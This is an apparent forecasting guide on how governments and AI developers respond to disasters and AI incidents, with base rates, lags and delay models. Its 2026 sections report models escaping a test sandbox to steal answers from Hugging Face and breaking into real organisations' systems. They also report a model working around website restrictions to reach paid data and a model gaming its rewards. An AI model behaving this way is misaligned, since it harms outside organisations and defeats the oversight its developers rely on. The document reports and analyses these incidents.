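The fastest responses drew on existing proposals. Many provisions of the Patriot Act had been on conservative legislators' wish lists for years, and Congress passed it long before the official commission on the September 11 attacks reported in 2004. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) reports that Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability since 1975, and that some supporters of a law had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would break the deadlock. The 17-month lag between the Exxon Valdez spill and the resulting law therefore leaves out 14 years of preparation. A modeler who applies that lag to a danger for which nobody has drafted a law will expect a response too soon.

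Much of the change that ended the growth of US nuclear power came before the Three Mile Island accident, though people often credit the accident with it. Baumgartner and Jones found that the group that had promoted nuclear power had lost control of policy by 1974, five years before the accident. The accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Birkland recounts that the industry could present it as a success because backup systems had worked.

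After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of school funding. Birkland and a colleague found that Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and money for school security, because it had the constitutional power and political support to do so. The 2022 gun law came a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, so a forecaster can't attribute it to Sandy Hook alone.

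COVID-19 killed far more people than the other seven events combined. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks for years beforehand, and few researchers did the most dangerous work, so restricting it would have affected few people. Yet *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that work on making viruses more dangerous continued mostly unrestricted worldwide as of August 2025, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, so whether the case counts as a failure depends on which response the modeler is looking for, such as research restrictions or an international agreement.

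### Studies that count

Researchers who compare many events find weaker effects than the famous cases suggest.

Kahn studied 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, 15 of them on bills linked to five disasters, including Love Canal and the Exxon Valdez. Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on those 15 bills than on other environmental bills in the same year. Kahn attributes this to the disaster bills being more ambitious. Their sponsors had voted for the environmentalist side 73% of the time over their careers, compared with 57% for the sponsors of other bills. On this account, disasters change which proposals reach a vote more than they change legislators' views.

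Kahn also measured how quickly attention fades. Mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings fell from 52 in 1979–80 to 3 in 1987–88, roughly halving with each two-year Congress. This means about 70% of attention survived each year. A survival rate of 0.7 would be too low for the laws themselves, since most of those in the table outlasted the attention that produced them.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compared US states that had a mass shooting with states that didn't, from 1989 to 2014. A shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state's legislature by about 15% over the next year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. But there was no significant increase in laws that tightened gun control, and in states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened it roughly doubled. A modeler who measured the response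 by counting bills would capture its size but not whether it tightened or loosened gun control.

Luca and colleagues could classify only 37% of the enacted laws as clearly tightening or loosening, and their method can't detect a national response that affects all states equally. But because where shootings happen is random, their study is still better evidence about cause and effect than a list of famous disasters.

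*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest comparison. It compares 85 countries' average ratings of their own disaster policies for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015. Ratings didn't improve more in countries that had more frequent or more severe disasters. Japan and Chile both had economic losses several times their long-run averages, but Japan reported no change and Chile one of the largest improvements.

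About 74% of the countries improved, including countries with milder years, so someone who looked only at countries hit by unusually bad disasters could have credited the disasters for the improvement. The ratings are self-reported and four years is a short time, so the study is weak evidence against slow effects. Balleisen suggests that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more.

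### From cases to a base rate and a lag

The modeler has to define success before turning cases into a base rate. Suppose success means a major federal law aimed at the problem within five years. Five of the eight events in the table qualify, or 63%. Three Mile Island doesn't qualify because it led only to rules from an existing regulator, and Sandy Hook doesn't because its law came too late. If every base rate were equally plausible beforehand and the eight cases were a random sample, there would be a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 35% and 83%.

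The lags come from the same cases, including those without a law:

| Time since the event | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the eight events followed by a major law | 25% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 63% |

The average lag among the five successes is 1.6 years. This average applies only to laws that pass within five years, so a modeler who uses it for every incident assumes that every incident leads to a law within that time.

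The difference is large in the five-year example. Suppose a serious incident happens at the end of the first year, and any law brings a full-strength response from the start of the year after it passes. If a law always passes after 1.6 years, the response covers the fourth and fifth years and the five-year risk is 11.3%. With the shares in the table, there is a 25% chance that the response starts in the third year, 12.5% that it starts in the fourth, 12.5% that it starts in the fifth and 50% that it comes too late. The risk is then

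0.25 × 8.3% + 0.125 × 11.3% + 0.125 × 17.1% + 0.5 × 28.0% = 19.6%

Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it. A model with the same limit would miss the laws that followed Love Canal and the Cuyahoga fire, though with so few cases, any exact cutoff is a guess.

### Why the base rate is probably too high

People remember some disasters because they changed the law. Matejova's *Silver Linings* traces how the Torrey Canyon, Santa Barbara and Exxon Valdez oil spills pushed institutions in new directions. These were among the most influential spills in recent history, so they can show how a spill changes institutions but not how often spills do so. Few Americans remember the 1986 chemical spill in Basel, Switzerland, which killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine and, as Kahn notes, got relatively little news coverage.

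A modeler can roughly correct for this selection bias. Suppose events that led to a law are four times as likely to end up on the modeler's list as events that didn't. The odds that an event on the list led to a law are 5 to 3, so the true odds would be a quarter of that, or 5 to 12, and the base rate would fall from 63% to 29%. The factor of four is invented, so it is better to start from a list compiled without regard to the outcome, as Luca and colleagues did with shootings and Nohrstedt and colleagues did with a disaster database.

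Across different kinds of disaster, severity is a poor predictor of the response. The deadliest event in the table had one of the weakest responses, while an oil spill that directly killed no one led to a major law. Within one kind of disaster, severity does seem to matter. Each additional death in a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 2.3%. But mass shootings account for only 0.13% of US gun deaths, and Luca and colleagues found that a death in a mass shooting affects legislation far more than a death in an ordinary homicide. A modeler who uses a number of deaths as the trigger for a response should also consider whether those deaths happen together and on camera.

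A response may also address only the kind of accident that prompted it. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on tankers, which could not have prevented the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout at an offshore well. In a model, this narrow focus lowers the response's effectiveness. If a law removes 80% of the hazard from one kind of failure, and that kind makes up a quarter of the total hazard, the law's effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

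Each correction raises the risk in the five-year example:

| Assumption after an incident at the end of the first year | Five-year risk |
|---|---|
| A law always passes after the average lag | 11.3% |
| Laws pass as often and as fast as in the eight cases | 19.6% |
| The same, corrected for memorable successes | 24.1% |
| The same, and the law covers only a quarter of the hazard | 27.1% |
| No response | 28.0% |

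A forecaster could cite the same history for the first figure or the fourth.

### Conditions for an AI warning shot

The cases may also be the wrong ones. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots*, asked whether reactions to COVID-19 and Hiroshima are a fair guide to how governments would react to a warning about AI. Instead of picking a comparison, a modeler can ask which features an AI incident would need. A framework that AI policy analysts published in 2026 lists eight:

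- **Likely:** the event has a realistic chance of happening.
- **Timely:** it comes early enough for people to prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** it happens fast enough that people don't get used to it.
- **Unexpected:** it surprises people enough to change their minds.
- **Attributed:** people blame AI, rightly or wrongly.
- **Backlash:** it turns them against further AI development.
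- **Response available:** a policy is ready, with advocates in a position to push it.

The analysts judged several kinds of incident on the first seven conditions. They left out the last because it depends little on the event.

| Incident | In its favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI, and people may want more AI for medicine |
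| AI in military command | Already happening | Gradual and mostly secret, and commanders like the results |
| Armed robots used against crowds | Visceral | People may blame the police or the manufacturer, or have got used to robots in war |
| AI-written software that makes drones far better | Could alarm security officials | Governments may invest more in AI |
| AI cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Likely, visceral and fairly easy to trace to AI | People expect such attacks and may respond with AI defenses |

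For the cyberattack, the analysts compared two earlier cases that didn't involve AI. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged nothing physically but caused fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States. Disruption that people notice in their daily lives seems to matter more than technical sophistication. If the attacker were a hostile state, though, people would probably direct most of their anger at that state.

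The analysts concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that policymakers shouldn't wait for one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* is similarly pessimistic about deaths with an unclear link to AI, which it predicts would probably lead to a confused debate and leave people less worried about the next case because they had heard the same arguments before.

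Attribution and backlash fit the historical cases well. The source of the oil on the Alaskan beaches was clear, while scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. Americans disagreed about what caused the school shootings, and the nuclear industry could still claim success after the Three Mile Island accident. Surprise fits less well, because supporters of an oil-spill law had been expecting a catastrophe and aviation security experts already knew that attackers could rush a cockpit. Having a policy ready to adopt may have mattered more than any of these factors, but the verdicts omit it. All of these judgments were made in hindsight, so they are a weak test of the framework.

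The eight conditions aren't independent and may not all be necessary. A sudden event is more likely to be visceral, and a very strong backlash might make up for the lack of a ready policy. A modeler therefore shouldn't multiply the eight probabilities, which would give a 17% chance of success if each were 80%. It is safer to use the list to compare incidents, then estimate the chance of a law directly for each kind of incident.

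### Concern without a disaster

Some AI safety advocates think that waiting for a disaster is unnecessary as well as grim. They argue that concern about AI has grown for years, and faster in 2026, and that job losses, minor incidents and public letters can all add to it. They also reject the comparison with oil spills and shootings. In their view, politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were rarely at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The advocates think politicians who understood this would treat AI more like a possible war. Their best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had detonated one.

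The nuclear comparison supports only half of the argument. Governments recognized the danger early but, as Ord pointed out, built the weapons anyway. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on the terms.

US nuclear *power* and the ozone layer are better cases for the advocates. US regulation of nuclear power changed well before Three Mile Island. In 1974, two scientists warned that the gases in aerosol sprays might be destroying the ozone layer, and the United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But the sprays had cheap substitutes, which is less true of frontier AI. The improvements that Nohrstedt and colleagues found in most countries also didn't depend on how badly disasters had hit those countries, though improvements such as stronger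 flood warnings have few organized opponents.

Thalidomide and the Exxon Valdez support the opposite view. In both cases, legislators had worked on reforms for years against strong industry opposition, and a disaster got a law passed. Frontier AI resembles these cases more closely, because strict limits would cost powerful companies a great deal. That makes an incident more likely to affect whether a law passes, but it doesn't justify assigning zero probability to a law passing without one.

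A responsive model can include both routes by giving a law a small chance of passing each year and raising that chance after an incident. Even a small chance matters if it starts early. In the five-year example, suppose no incident happens, but each year there is a 10% chance that a full-strength law passes and takes effect the following year. The five-year risk is then 22.0%, which is lower than the 24.1% after an incident with the corrected base rate.

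## Estimating the response from reactions to AI, 2022 to 2026

The public record of reactions to advanced AI covers only four years, but it involves the governments and companies whose behavior a forecast has to predict. A modeler can turn it into data by recording what triggered each reaction, how long it took, whether it was enforceable and whether it lasted. Failed proposals belong in the data too, because leaving them out would inflate the base rate, just as leaving out forgotten disasters does.

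### Governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following September, fifteen companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out that companies faced no punishment for breaking them. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. That July the administration published an AI Action Plan for keeping the US ahead, along with orders to speed up data center construction and promote AI exports, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes.

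The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels, according to PPC Land (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an order that lets developers submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order is structured much like the requirement he had revoked, but participation is voluntary.

The White House had invited AI executives to a late May signing of an almost identical draft of the order, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Trump feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. An earlier draft had allowed for 90 days of government access, and BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The signed version rules out mandatory licensing, according to Carahsoft's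 *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

The White House went over the resulting framework with four AI companies in early August. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), Goryachev reports that the capability threshold for review is classified. In September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until it is published, outside forecasters know that this response function has a step, but they don't know the capability level at which it occurs.

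In the US, states have passed the binding laws. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over severe harm. Exactly a year later the governor signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

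Federal politicians have tried to stop such laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules 99 to 1 in July 2025, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override them. The framework had not become law by July, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

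The break-in at Hugging Face brought the next round of reactions. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, 2026, without knowing whose AI was responsible (Willison, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned down, and the models broke out of an isolated environment to steal the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, citing the incident, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Among other things, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems.

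The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

| Starting point | Government response | Lag | Binding? | Did it last? |
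|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | First voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 8 months | No | No end date, but no enforcement |
| ChatGPT | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 11 months | Partly | Revoked after 15 months |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | EU AI Act in force, August 2024 | 39 months | Yes | Commission proposed delaying some rules in November 2025 |
| SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 20 months | Yes | So far |
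| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Trump's executive order, June 2026 | 2 months | No | So far |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 2 days | Only if passed | – |
| OpenAI's disclosure | White House accord, September 2026 | 10 weeks | No | Too recent to judge |

Official statements are a poor substitute for this kind of record. In mid-September 2026, several AI company leaders called for slower development. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Trump wasn't interested and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Yet that same month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the accord mentioned possible future "laws or regulations". A modeler who scored officials' words would have recorded both a flat refusal and the beginnings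 of cooperation within about two weeks. Singer expects China's position to soften if its own companies' models show signs of catastrophic risk.

### Developers

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons, although it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The response therefore began when testing could not rule out the danger, and the actual danger at that point may be well below the level at which testing could confirm it.

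Developers have also relaxed their precautions, as Anthropic did when it loosened its framework in February 2026. But that same month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training because a model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

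OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases of Claude breaking into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company stopped all cyber tests on July 23, the day the review began. It later paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

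In late July, more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 had signed.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions to get data that required a fee. The practical impact was minimal, but the company cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

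Then on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research.

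| Starting point | Developer response | Lag | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic adds stricter safeguards | None: in place at release | Kept for later models |
| Reward gaming, February 2026 | Anthropic discards three days of training | Unpublished | One-off |
| Faulty training tasks, spring 2026 | Anthropic freezes changes to them | Unpublished | About a month, but new checks stayed |
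| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 2026 | OpenAI tightens research controls | 5 days or less | Strictest controls to last until flaws are fixed |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | Anthropic stops cyber tests | 2 days | Under six weeks, but new controls stayed |
| Actions on real websites, 2026 | Anthropic cuts web access in internal tests | Unpublished | Too recent to judge |
| No single incident | Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | – | Until January, unless extended |

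Nobody outside the companies could enforce any of these steps.

### Three speeds of response

The lags fall into three groups. Developers changed their practices within days. Voluntary agreements and executive orders took 2 to 11 months. The two statutes with measured lags took 20 and 39 months. A model with a single lag for "regulation and caution" would be badly wrong about at least two of these groups.

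The lag before a statute depends heavily on which event the modeler counts from. SB 53 came 34 months after ChatGPT, 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced and 12 months after SB 1047 was vetoed. The two-day lag for the AI Kill Switch Act is misleadingly short. Legislators could hardly have drafted a bill in two days, so they probably attached a fresh example to existing work. The bill fits Kingdon's account of solutions prepared before a suitable problem arises, but it has not yet passed.

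Developers also took much longer to notice incidents than to react to them. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, so the company took about three months to notice it, then acted in less than a day. Its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

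In the five-year example, danger doubles every year, so a three-month delay in noticing it means people respond to 84% of the current danger. A seven-month delay lowers this to 67%, and a 20-month delay, the time from SB 1047 to SB 53, would lower it to 31%. Developers would shorten their lag far more by monitoring better than by deciding faster, though the opposite is probably true for legislatures.

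OpenAI's disclosure shortened the lag at Anthropic, which began looking only after OpenAI published its findings. The two affected organizations Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions themselves. In Ding's model, a laboratory that publishes evidence of danger risks spurring on its rival. Here the evidence made a rival more careful, but it was evidence of a security failure, which gives a competitor less to copy than a new capability does.

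### What set the responses off

The 2023 commitments, both executive orders and Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 came after new capabilities, while the test shutdowns, the AI Kill Switch Act and the accord came after incidents. A model triggered only by incidents would therefore miss about half of these responses, including all those before 2026.

The clearest reversal came on January 20, 2025, when the federal response fell sharply because a newly elected president took office, even though AI had not become safer. A response function that depends only on perceived danger can't produce that drop, but the modeler can add it as a random event. Suppose the response in the five-year example is linear with accurate perception, which gives a risk of 10.9%. If a new government halves the response from the third year on, the risk is 19.5%. If there is an even chance of such a government, the risk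 is 15.2%.

Industry pressure seems to affect the size of a response more than its timing. The review period in the June order fell from 90 days to 30, and California replaced a bill about shutdowns and lawsuits with a law about transparency. In both cases a government still acted but did less than the first draft proposed. A modeler who estimates the response from draft bills should scale it down. These two cases don't show by how much, because each draft had other opponents and governments might have weakened both without industry pressure.

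The November training delay is harder to classify, because a modeler could reasonably count it as a response to capability, to incidents or to public pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay as a first step toward the safety laws the essay proposes. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei denied any specific incident was behind it. But pressure to slow down had grown after the summer's incidents, and METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

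### Does the response grow with capability?

Most of the entries date from 2026, when AI was most capable, so a simple count suggests that the response grows with capability. But part of the increase comes from better reporting. Anthropic says it now publishes more frequent reports on how its models behave, and a company that discarded three days of training in 2023 might never have mentioned it.

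The strength of each response is more informative than the number of responses. Federal policy went from a mandatory reporting rule in 2023 to a voluntary review in 2026, although AI became far more capable in between. State laws went from none to three. Anthropic's interventions have become larger, from three lost days in February to a delay of at least six weeks in November, though the two aren't equivalent because the first discarded finished work and the second postponed work that hadn't started.

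A modeler could therefore give each group its own response function. Developers' caution would rise with danger, state legislation would rise after a long lag, and federal policy would depend mostly on who is president. The three responses are hard to add together because they overlap. For example, a state law that requires a safety plan changes little at a company that already has a good one.

### How often responses reversed

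Biden's executive order is the only government response in the record that a successor revoked outright. None of the four statutes has been repealed, but this is weak evidence for a ratchet because the laws are so new. Their combined age is just under five years, counting from the EU act's entry into force and the signing of the three state laws. Even if each law had only a 62% chance of surviving each year, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no repeals. The referendum evidence is a much better basis for estimating how long laws survive because it tracks policies for decades.

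Regulation is more likely to be delayed than repealed. The European Commission proposed keeping the AI Act in place but delaying many of its rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. A modeler who recorded only whether the law still existed would miss such a delay.

Developers' pauses ended quickly because the companies designed them that way. Engineers who moved to security work in April could return once their teams met set criteria, and most had returned by early summer. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted its cyber tests and most of its paused training. But it kept the controls it had built in the meantime, including software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person. In the ratchet formula, the survival rate d is near 0 for the pauses and may be near 1 for the controls. Using a single value for both would make either the pauses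 last too long or the controls disappear too soon.

### Three triggers and one talkative company

The fourteen rows in the two tables contain far fewer than fourteen independent observations. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review, which uncovered more incidents, and both companies' reports contributed to the accord. Most of the record stems from three events: ChatGPT, Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face. Treating every row as independent would make the estimates look much more certain than they are.

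Six of the seven developer responses are also Anthropic's. The company publishes a lot about its own mistakes, and it may be more cautious than its competitors, or just more open. Companies that read OpenAI's disclosure and changed nothing had no reason to announce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the least cautious developer determines the risk, as Ord's argument suggests, a response function fitted to Anthropic's responses will be too optimistic.

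There is no control case either, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done in July if OpenAI had said nothing. Anthropic had also been strengthening its security since April. The closest comparison is between two governments' responses to Mythos. The European Commission confirmed an agreement for access to the model one day before Trump signed the June order. Because the two governments are so different, the timing suggests that the model, and not domestic politics alone, prompted them to act, though each could also have been reacting to the other.

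Finally, none of these events was a catastrophe, so the modeler has to extrapolate from small dangers to large ones. Anthropic's most serious incident, for example, exposed several hundred rows of a company's data.

### Two readings of the same record

One reading is that caution is accelerating. Within a year, Anthropic went from loosening its framework to postponing its next model, more than a thousand AI workers asked for help in slowing down, and an administration that had rejected AI safety rules set up a safety review. Amodei also describes a way for caution to spread. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it would explain why a step by one company might lead others to follow.

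The other reading is that people have taken steps that require little sacrifice and are easy to reverse. The federal review is voluntary, the accord has no penalties and every pause came with a plan to restart. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent. The training delay may not have been expensive, either. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors don't appear to have treated the delay as a serious loss, though one day's share price is weak evidence because other news can move it.

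Each reading implies a different response function. In the five-year example, suppose both functions start at r = 0.1. Under the accelerating-caution reading, the response triples whenever danger doubles, up to a maximum of 1. Under the cheap-steps reading, the response doubles once, to 0.2, and stays there because anything stronger would cost too much.

| Year | Untreated hazard | r, accelerating caution | Hazard left | r, cheap steps | Hazard left |
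|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.92% | 0.1 | 0.92% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.3 | 1.52% | 0.2 | 1.68% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.9 | 1.12% | 0.2 | 3.36% |
| 4 | 8% | 1 | 1.60% | 0.2 | 6.72% |
| 5 | 16% | 1 | 3.20% | 0.2 | 13.44% |
| **Five-year risk** | | | **8.1%** | | **24.0%** |

A forecaster who finds the two readings equally plausible gets a risk of 16.0%. Another voluntary pledge would do little to change that estimate, because it would fit both readings. A law that lets the government block a dangerous model, as Amodei proposes, would be much more useful evidence. It would fit the first reading much better, because companies couldn't quietly abandon it.

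Suppose such a law has a 60% chance of passing in the first year if caution is accelerating and a 10% chance if people take only steps that require little sacrifice. If it passes, the probability that caution is accelerating rises from 50% to 86% and the forecast falls to 10.4%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 31% and the forecast rises to 19.1%. The forecaster should write down these chances before the year begins, because it is too easy to decide afterward that whatever happened was what they expected under their preferred reading. The training delay, for example, can be interpreted as a substantial sacrifice or as good publicity.

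## Working out what a slowdown does to risk

The calculations so far have mostly used an invented effectiveness of 0.8. To estimate a real rule's effectiveness, a modeler has to work out how many months the rule would delay dangerous AI and then how much safer people would become in those months.

### From a rule to months of delay

In late 2026, members of the AI Futures Project estimated how much delay several rules would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers waiting periods and a late start to pretraining, the first stage of training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

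| Rule | What arrives later | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| New models wait 60–90 days before assisting AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| New models wait 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
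| Capabilities research gets at most 15% of computing power, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

During a waiting period, the company continues its research with its best approved model, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly behind the new one. How much this slows research depends on how fast AI is improving. If the speedup that AI gives researchers doubles every five months, a two-month-old model gives 76% of the newest model's speedup. If it doubles every month, the older model gives only 25%. Slower research also delays the next model, so the delays build up and later milestones move further than earlier ones. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

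The six-week delay has much less effect because research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the training run with better methods. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. A short delay to one run comes close to meeting both conditions. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

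A cap immediately reduces the computing power available for research, even while people still do much of the work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, slightly favors caps for this reason, but it also finds long-term advantages in waiting periods and presents a combination of the two as ideal.

Even a large cut in computing power causes a surprisingly modest delay in some models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the period from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It lasts 18 months if a lab spends half of its computing power on capabilities research. If the lab spends a share x instead, the length T in months satisfies

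2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Halving the share to 25% gives T = 22.1, a delay of only about four months. The square root reflects Gan's assumption that a lab with a quarter of the computing power does research half as fast. The lab's total computing power also doubles every six months, so the slowed lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

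By the same formula, a cut to 15% causes a delay of 7.4 months, while Larsen and Dean estimate a year. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, because the company in their example spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research before the cap. Starting from 64%, the formula gives about nine months.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. The model assumes AI doesn't cause explosive progress through software alone. A limit on computing power still has an effect if AI adds little to the speed of research, whereas a waiting period does almost nothing. The estimated effect of a limit depends less on how much the forecaster thinks AI speeds up research.

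The figures in the table are rough. Those for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. The main assumptions for the 60–90 day wait, which Lifland calls generous, are that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures assume that the company continues the practice throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their results are a weak check on Lifland's. The project's online policy explorer shows an example, but it is a single trajectory that may differ considerably from the median.

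### From delay to lower hazard

A delay can lower the five-year risk without lowering the total risk. If a slowdown holds the hazard in the five-year example at 1% for an extra year, the yearly hazards become 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the five-year risk falls from 28.0% to 15.2%. But the year with a 16% hazard still comes a year later. The risk over all six years is 28.7%, slightly higher than the 28.0% without a delay, because the delay adds a year at 1%. A modeler should therefore compare risks over the same increase in capability as well as over the same number of years.

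Gan's equation for the monthly hazard separates the ways in which delay can help or harm:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

State hazard is the monthly danger from models that are already in use, and it rises with their capability. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable model, whose properties nobody knows yet. Slower progress adds months of state hazard but leaves the total step hazard the same, because capability still rises by the same amount. The benefit of delay is that S, the stock of safety knowledge, has more time to grow, and if it doesn't grow, delay makes catastrophe more likely.

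In Gan's scenario, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of delay multiplies the later hazard by exp(−0.086), a reduction of about 8%. Applying this to the delays above gives a rough estimate of each rule's effectiveness. The last column applies that estimate to all five hazards in the five-year example, even though a slowdown would spread them over more than five years.

| Rule | Delay | Effectiveness | Total risk |
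|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 28.0% |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2.5 days | 0.01 | 27.8% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 0.08 | 26.1% |
| 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.26–0.35 | 21.3–18.9% |
| 15% cap | 12 months | 0.64 | 10.6% |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the extra months of state hazard and assume that the whole delay comes before the danger. The 0.64 is also not independent evidence that a year's delay works. Gan chose the growth rate of S to match the AI Futures Project's illustrative risk caps, which lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and treated those caps as a 12-month pause. The last row therefore mostly reflects the project's own judgment.

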